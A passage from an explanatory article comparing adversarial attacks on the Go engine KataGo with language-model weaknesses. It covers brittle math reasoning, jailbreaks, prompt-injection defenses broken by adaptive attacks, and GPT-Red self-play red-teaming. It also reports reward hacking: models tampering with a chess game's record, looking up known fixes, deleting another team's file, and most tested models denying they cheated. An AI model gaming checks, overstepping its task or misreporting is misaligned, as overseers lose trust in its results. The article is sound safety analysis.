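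Still, it is hard to explain all of the transfer this way. DeepScaleR scored 68% on Yang's 1,060 problems, up from 60% for its starting model, even though Yang had removed every problem that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. The length limit could explain much of this gain, because the starting model reached it on about 8% of its answers. But ProRL scored 11 points higher than the same starting model, which is more than the limit alone could explain, although ProRL's training data may have included some of the problems.

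Evidence of transfer therefore rules out the simplest version of the argument from Go, that a reward produces skill only on the exact situations in training. KataGo had already shown this was wrong by playing well in new middle-game positions. The argument could still hold for problems where the model misapplies what it has learned. Average scores are little help in finding these problems, so researchers have to look for them directly.

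### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

One way to look for these gaps is to change the details of a problem that a model can already solve. Yao and colleagues rewrote competition problems as templates. In one problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the model has to work out where they meet. The template varies the speeds and computes the new answer. They made up to five variants of each problem, about 440 in total.

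The researchers scored each model on the average share of variants it got right and the share of problems for which it got every variant right. The table shows accuracy on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

| Model | Original problems | Variants, average | All variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no RLVR | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
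| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.4% |

Yao and colleagues emphasize the last column and conclude that some RLVR methods rely on superficial shortcuts. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each of five variants would solve all five only about a third of the time, even if it had no particular weakness. A fairer comparison would be with how often the model solves the original problem five times in a row.

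In the average column, the model without RLVR lost the most, at 38% of its original accuracy, compared with an average of about 10% for the five RLVR models of the same size. Yao and colleagues report that the all-variants score on these problems fell by an average of 47.9% for RLVR models, but that figure includes the model without RLVR. Excluding it, the average is 38.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because some of the RLVR models had also learned from a stronger model's solutions. But it gives no sign that RLVR makes models more dependent on particular numbers.

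Stronger models also lost some accuracy on harder problems when the numbers changed. On the 2025 competition, the average fell from 81.5% to 75.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 93.4% to 87.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Some of the original problems may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the scores on the originals but not on the variants.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used a method closer to that of the Go attacks. They had one language model rewrite math problems, for up to 20 rounds each, until DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer. They succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems. About 20% of the successful rewrites also made DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained with RLVR, answer incorrectly. But when people checked these rewrites, only 60% still had the original meaning.

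The researchers then picked three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tried each sentence on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is the source of the widely quoted "300%" increase.

The higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Part of the increase may therefore come from giving the model three chances to fail, since three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. On its own, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, while the advice about saving raised it by 70% and the fact about cats had no effect. None of the sentences caused errors on problems from the AMC and AIME, two American high-school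 competitions, but R1 got 1% of olympiad problems wrong. The sentences also made R1's answers longer, with 16% more than doubling in length.

R1 could still answer more than 95% of the problems, whereas the cyclic adversary beat KataGo in nearly every game. But much less effort went into attacking R1. The cyclic adversary trained at length against KataGo itself, while Rajeev and colleagues had a general-purpose chatbot try rewordings against a weaker model than R1. They also wanted sentences that would cause errors on any problem. A search for one narrow type of problem that R1 always gets wrong might find much worse failures.

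### Humanity's First Exam

These experiments with altered problems used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best models have improved a great deal since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

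The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across a whole family of questions and on repeated tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest of the five scored 80.5%, and some smaller models did far worse.

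The exam was a search for weak spots, not a sample of ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The search was mild, though, because nobody optimized the questions against the models that later took the test.

It also can't isolate the effect of RLVR, since these models go through several kinds of training. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because it can't recover a detail that the model misread in the picture.

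The drop from about 97% to 86% doesn't necessarily mean the models have particular blind spots. Independent errors on 3% of answers would reduce the chance of a perfect record to 89% over four answers and 61% over sixteen. All five models also solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. KataGo's weakness is different, because even a much longer search often fails to correct it. Asking several times and comparing the answers would probably catch many of the errors on the easy questions.

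## Are jailbreaks the same kind of failure?

A person writing a jailbreak can keep revising the text until a particular model complies, much as the cyclic adversary kept training until it beat KataGo. The developer trains the model to refuse a sample of harmful requests, but the attacker can send any text outside that sample. When the developer adds a successful jailbreak to the training data, the model usually learns to refuse it and similar ones, and attackers look for another. KataGo's repaired networks likewise resisted old ring attacks better than new ones.

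### A competent answer to the wrong request

KataGo and a jailbroken model fail in different ways. KataGo fails at the task its reward measured, which is winning the game. A jailbroken model may explain accurately and clearly how to make a poison, but it fails by doing a task its developer had trained it to refuse.

Developers also teach refusal differently from mathematics or Go. In the jailbreak tasks that OpenAI used to train its automated attacker, *GPT-Red*, a rubric measures how close the model's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Applying a rubric takes judgment, and another model usually does it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that models used to grade safety also have exploitable weaknesses.

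A jailbreak can succeed for at least two reasons. The training may have included no similar requests, or it may have included them but the grader rewarded the wrong answers. Only the first of these can happen in Go, because the win signal is always correct. Jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that exact rewards leave gaps, since the rewards used to train refusals are rarely exact.

Refusing also conflicts with being helpful. A question about poisons may come from a nurse or a novelist, and a model that refuses all such questions is less useful. KataGo has no such conflict, because judging a ring correctly can only help it win. However, a language model can decline when a request looks suspicious, and its developer can put a filter around it, whereas a Go engine has to keep playing.

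The general lesson about worst-case performance applies to jailbreaks, since a model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a test and still comply with one that an attacker has worked on. The specific claim about verifiable rewards is less relevant because those rewards mostly trained the skills that a jailbreak gives access to, not the refusals it gets around. Still, Go suggests that if developers had a perfect grader for harmful answers, grading errors would no longer cause jailbreaks, but attackers could still find requests that the model fails to refuse.

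### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defense by running a fixed collection of known attacks against it. Let $s(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, $K$ the collection, and $A$ everything an attacker could submit. The test measures the left side of

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{a\in K}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}s(a)$$

but security depends on the right side. The left side can be close to 0 while the right side is close to 1. Fixed tests are still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on static jailbreak evaluations, followed by one on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

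Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported near-zero attack success rates. Each automated method proposed attacks, scored the results, kept what worked and repeated the process. One version trained a language model as the attacker using GRPO, which developers also use to train models on verifiable rewards.

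| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
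| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |

With fixed attacks, the success rate against the first two defenses was as low as 1%, and against MetaSecAlign it was 2%.

These results show that the defenses can fail, but not how much effort an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed their attacks a large amount of computation, and some attacks received detailed feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. They tested different defenses on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. They still see some practical value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

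Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign most resemble KataGo's seeded training, because each trains a model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that this approach had already failed for image classifiers. There, only optimizing new attacks during training produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. Training with an adaptive attacker in mind doesn't guarantee resistance either, since Data Sentinel's detector was tuned to anticipate such attacks and still failed.

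People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a selected subset of defenses and scenarios they collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automated search. Similarly, in Go, Kellin Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the cyclic attack far more often than the program that discovered it did.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. This time is a rough counterpart to the computation needed to train an adversary in Go. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations that began in November 2023.

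Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had concentrated their defenses on the most dangerous subjects. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

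However, every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The longer times also don't necessarily mean that the models themselves had become better at refusing. The institute tests a system's safeguards, and a filter outside the model could account for much of the delay.

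More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort instead. Similarly, a Go engine could become superhuman without learning to protect its rings of stones.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined the effect of model size more directly, on tasks such as recognizing spam. Researchers trained models of many sizes in rounds, on a mixture of ordinary data and attacked examples. Enough rounds brought the attack's success rate below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. Larger models that started out more resistant kept their advantage, but training didn't widen it.

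This training helped even when it used only 0.001% as much computation as the model's original training. The gains also held against a stronger version of the attack used in training, which is encouraging, but a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

### Prompt injection is closer to the Go attacks

An assistant that obeys an injected instruction to send private files to a stranger has failed at the task its user gave it. A program can often detect this failure, for example by checking whether the files were sent. In some of the training tasks in *GPT-Red*, a model is told to keep a PIN secret or to convert text into a fixed format, but it also receives a message meant to make it disobey. A program checks whether the model followed the original instruction.

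| | Cyclic attack | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Win the game | Refuse harmful requests | Do what the user asked |
| Result of the attack | The engine loses | The model helps, often competently | The model follows the attacker's instruction |
| Reward in training | Exact | Mostly graders' judgments | Exact for some tasks |

Prompt injection still differs from the Go attacks in that KataGo fails to recognize that its stones are in danger, while a model that obeys an injected instruction usually understands it well enough to carry it out but is wrong about whose instructions to follow. OpenAI tries to train its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above any in a web page or file.

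Indirect injections, which arrive in outside material, are harder to resist than direct ones, which are in the user's own message. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figures OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, which are 99.99% resistance to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. Indirect injections therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often, although the two tests may differ in difficulty. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

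An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

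These figures can be read like pass@$k$, with the attacker in place of the model solving a problem. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate after only ten attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.178)^{10}\approx 86\%$$

Even after 200 attempts, the actual rate was lower than that, and about a fifth of the cases withstood every attempt. Some cases must therefore be much more vulnerable than others, which an average rate per attempt doesn't show.

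Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a May 2026 listing of benchmark results, gives attack success rates of 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies have since released stronger models, and rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

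### More reasoning and more search

A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers, much as a Go engine can search longer before it moves. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra reasoning protects a model from attacks. The researchers let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computation per answer, but didn't train them on the attacks. In many cases, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer, with important exceptions. The researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

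That is a better result than the original KataGo got from search, since it still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary at ten million visits. One possible reason is that a model may already have learned the rule it needs, such as not to follow instructions on a web page, and only need time to apply it. KataGo's search can't correct a misjudged ring until it reaches the capture.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a more general explanation, that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this account, a model that has learned something about attacked inputs can combine that knowledge with its instructions, but a model that misreads the input gains little from thinking longer. In the paper's experiments, extra reasoning increased resistance more in models that were already more resistant, and differences in model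 size didn't explain the pattern.

Some of the Go results fit this hypothesis. The engine trained through nine rounds of ring attacks gained far more from deeper search than the original KataGo had, at least against outside adversaries. But the two engines faced different adversaries, and the last adversary from the arms race still won many of its games against the trained engine even when that engine searched deeply.

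Longer reasoning can also make a model less secure. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, resist attacks better when they reason longer. But this result assumes that the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was accessible, more of it consistently made the models less robust.

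Longer reasoning could give a model more chances to produce something harmful. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of containing harmful material, 100 steps would contain some about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time. A refusal at the end wouldn't help if the attacker had already read the material. A Go engine, by contrast, loses nothing by considering a bad move that it doesn't play.

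### Training against automated attackers

Developers usually collect successful attacks against a finished model and then train the next version on them. As a result, attackers adapt to a model that is about to change, and defenders learn from old attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cycle with self-play. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single model writes attacks and responds to them, a separate reward model decides which role won, and the model improves at both roles together.

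The researchers proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will respond safely to any input. A defender can always be safe by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must do at least that well against the current attacks. The attacker can't gain by switching to another attack, so no other attack works either. But the guarantee depends on reaching equilibrium, and KataGo's self-play wasn't guaranteed to reach one. "Safe" here also means that the reward model rates the response as safe, and that rating may be wrong.

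In tests on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, Self-RedTeam found more varied attacks than the method it was compared with. In the best case, it improved the safety of models already trained on human preferences by 95% across 14 benchmarks. But the benchmarks don't measure what an attacker trained against the finished models could achieve.

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train *GPT-Red*, with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. In each round, the attacker receives a task that another model, the defender, is about to perform and a place where it may insert text, such as one email or one search result. It tries attacks on the defender and revises them based on the responses before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker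 earns reward if its attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the task.

*GPT-Red* found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, as the cyclic adversary did in Go. It therefore trained its attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. In a smaller self-play run, later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, which is evidence that they were improving overall and not just gaining against some defenders while losing ground against others.

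In one comparison, the finished attacker, *GPT-Red*, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, while people succeeded in 13%. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than automated search. OpenAI's researchers caution that people may still invent kinds of attack that the program wouldn't generate.

OpenAI then used *GPT-Red*'s attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the attacker's success rate fell sharply. Only 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the attacker had discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. KataGo's nine-round engine, by contrast, became weaker at ordinary Go.

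The gains extended beyond the attacks used in training, but unevenly. In one test described in *GPT-Red*, the researchers sorted attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In others, they withheld one set of tasks from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, which were chosen to be hard. Some of the remaining failures may reflect errors in the test labels. In the contest scenarios, also absent from training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time.

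Most of these tests use new tasks or new attacks, but the attacker is still *GPT-Red*, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. One exception is TensorTrust, an outside collection. GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training.

KataGo's repairs failed when adversaries continued training against the repaired networks. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to freeze it and train the attacker further. *GPT-Red* can revise an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, but it trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that new threats kept appearing as it scaled up self-play and that further training reduced those too. An attacker trained against the finished model would therefore probably find some new weaknesses, though it might need far more computation than the cyclic adversary did.

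## Is reward hacking the same failure, with the model as the attacker?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come from outsiders who search for inputs that make a model fail. Verifiable-reward training runs a similar search without an outsider, because the model tries different answers and training reinforces any that the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

In a comparison with the Go experiments, the model in training is the adversary and the verifier is the victim, because the verifier stays fixed while the model learns to get past it. This requires no intent to attack and no knowledge that the verifier has a flaw. KataGo's adversary likewise started from random weights, with no information about rings.

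### Main systems and their helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR AI, applies the Go results to this situation. It distinguishes a main system, which will eventually act in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. A helper might be a model that scores answers or a tool that looks for signs of dangerous behavior. The essay's main concern is that the main system will exploit a helper and end up with goals its developers didn't want. Attacks by outsiders on the main system are a secondary concern.

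The risk depends on how well the main system can exploit the helper and how much it gains by doing so. The essay's ratings of this risk are judgments, not measurements. It rates the risk as high when a learned model supplies the reward, because training maximizes the helper's score. It rates the risk as low to medium for a system that learns by imitating people, since such a system gains little by fooling a grader. Tools that only inspect the finished system get the same rating, but if developers adjust the training and try again after every alarm, they may select a system that the tool fails to catch.

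Even Go engines trained to resist an opponent turned out to be exploitable, and a model that grades answers usually has no such training. But developers can correct the grader while the model it grades is still learning, whereas the KataGo networks were frozen while their adversaries trained against them. That helps only if developers notice an exploit and respond before the model has learned to depend on it.

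The helpers in the essay are mostly neural networks. A verifier can also be an ordinary program, and some programs leave much less to exploit than others.

### What each kind of verifier can get wrong

Reward hacking differs from KataGo's failure because it depends on a faulty reward. The rules of Go settle who won, so KataGo was rewarded in training only for real wins. Whenever an opponent exposed one of its mistakes, the reward pushed KataGo towards correcting it. If a verifier is faulty, a model that finds the fault is rewarded for exploiting it. More exploration would therefore help correct KataGo's mistakes, but it can make reward hacking worse.

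Reward hacking supports the claim that a verifier can grade nearly all ordinary answers correctly and still fail on answers that training has selected for passing it. It does not support the related claim that an exact reward leaves gaps, because the reward that was hacked was not exact.

Even a game's rules are an exact test of who won only if the player can't change the record of the game. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some reasoning models changed the stored position to one in which they were winning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game unprompted, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. KataGo couldn't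 have learned to do this, because it could only place a stone or pass.

The verifiers in common use differ in how much they leave unchecked:

| Verifier | What it checks | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The final position | The player alters the record of the game |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | The formal statement doesn't mean what people intended, or the checker has a bug |
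| Unit tests | A program's output on chosen inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
| Answer matching | The final answer only | The model guesses, or reasons badly and is lucky |
| Model judge | Whatever its instructions describe | The answer looks better to the judge than it is |

The order of the middle rows depends on the task. Matching answers is very reliable if the only aim is the right number, but it reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound.

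*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) starts from the fact that a unit test can show that a program is wrong, but no finite set of tests can show that it is right on every input. Flaws are also common in widely used collections of coding tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, accepted an incorrect fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a harder collection, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

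Model judges can be much worse. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading AI agents on errands in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts and booking cabs, using 450 attempts that people had labeled by hand. Only 53% of the attempts that a model judge accepted had succeeded. The figure was 99% for a verifier that matched details such as ID numbers exactly and used the judge only for free text. That is still an average over a fixed set of attempts, so training against this verifier could make its rare errors more common.

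### How training amplifies a verifier's errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{\Pr(\text{correct})}_{p_G}+\underbrace{\Pr(\text{wrong but accepted})}_{p_H}$$

Training raises the share of answers that are accepted, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, of which one is right, three are wrong but accepted, and four are rejected. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives each of the four accepted answers an advantage of +1, and three quarters of that reinforcement goes to wrong answers.

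What happens next depends on which kind of accepted answer is ahead. In the simplest case, the model chooses among three answers (one right, one wrong but accepted, one rejected) and training can adjust each separately. The result of Moya and colleagues then reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(1-p_G-p_H)\,(p_H-p_G)$$

Between the right answer and the wrong one, whichever is already more common increases its lead. Both can become more frequent for a while, because both replace the rejected answer.

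In a real network the answers share parameters, so learning one also changes the probability of others. If updates that make right answers more likely relative to rejected ones boost accepted wrong answers even more, hacking can take over from a smaller initial share. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose at first and then fell. When 10% were wrong, both reward and correctness improved.

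They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

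Before the reinforcement learning began, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. This made the outcome easy to reach, so the experiment shows how far training can amplify a known hack but doesn't measure how often a model would discover one.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect from training records alone whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. Imagine two versions of a task with the same verifier, where all the accepted answers are right in one version but some are wrong in the other. The model receives the same rewards in both, so its answers, updates and learning curves follow the same pattern. Developers therefore need some other source of information about which answers are correct.

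### Which verifier errors do the most damage

In most domains, researchers can't measure how far a verifier is from the truth, because they have no better measure of correctness. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by studying programs that decide whether an AI agent may take an action. Each program bases its decision on ten features, such as the tool the agent is trying to use and the user's role. The model had to explain a decision by naming the features that produced it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered in each case.

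The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several imperfect verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731 out of 1. Where two figures are given, the researchers repeated the run.

| Reward used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Score from an outdated program with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
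| Score based on a language model's reading of the explanation | 0.865 |
| Exact score with 5% random errors about which features the model named | 0.821 |
| The same with 15% random errors | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last verifier did the most harm. It never lowers a score for naming extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first run, the verifier scored the model's explanations at 0.940 on new cases, while their true score was 0.667.

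Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The outdated program, by contrast, often gave the wrong score but still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it will do. The most harmful errors in these runs were overly generous ones that the model could trigger with a simple change in behavior. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with other software, hardware and models. Training with the generous verifier led to a lower true score than training with the exact one in all ten of these runs, and a clearly lower one in seven. But the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, much smaller than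 the original 0.22, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A model may need some skill before it can exploit the flaw. When one model started from a true score of 0.764 instead of 0.672, its loss was 0.09 instead of 0.02.

Model judges show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then graded the same answers, and the researchers counted a point the judge had awarded as wrong only if all three rejected it.

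At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the points the model had just begun to earn credit for. Under the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising.

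Before training, the weak judge's average-case error was low: it wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical points it checked in the original model's answers. The later figures count only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable, but the rise during training shows that average accuracy on a fixed set of answers can miss errors that emerge as the model trains.

The judges' mistakes were mostly ordinary. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer because it was on roughly the right topic. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training. The model mostly produced more answers that triggered mistakes the judges were already making. In Go, by contrast, the adversary found a strategy that KataGo almost never met in self-play.

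One reason may be that RLVR can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it, just as it can reinforce only the solutions the model samples. The limited exploration that leaves gaps in a model's skills also partly protects the verifier. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and trained Qwen 3 models on them. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

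The model family also matters. The EleutherAI team fine-tuned two models on examples of some kinds of exploit. When asked to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of the kinds that weren't in the examples. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used about 25% of those kinds, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%.

### How often models cheat in practice

Most measurements outside such experiments are of finished models taking tests, so they show habits that training may have encouraged rather than an attack on the training verifier. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside, is an exception. It describes a reinforcement learning run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump. The task files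 still contained each software project's history, which gave the model a way to cheat.

The coding-tool company Cursor looked for the same problem in finished models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the bugs it looked up, so the model evidently could have solved most of them without looking up the fix.

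METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reported high rates of cheating on some difficult tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On tasks requiring eight hours or more, at least 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (URIBurner, 2026), a summary of the METR report.

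The UK's AI Security Institute found lower rates when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the task's scope or broke the rules, for example by searching for a published solution or attacking a system that wasn't a target. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

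The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

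OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan gives a rate of 8.0% for Google's stronger Gemini 4 Neon.

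These rates can't be combined into one estimate, because the groups used different tasks and definitions of cheating. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Jain found that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model not to stop working. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero describes, asking a model not to reward hack lowered the rate only from 80% to 70%. Asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

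### Do more capable models cheat more?

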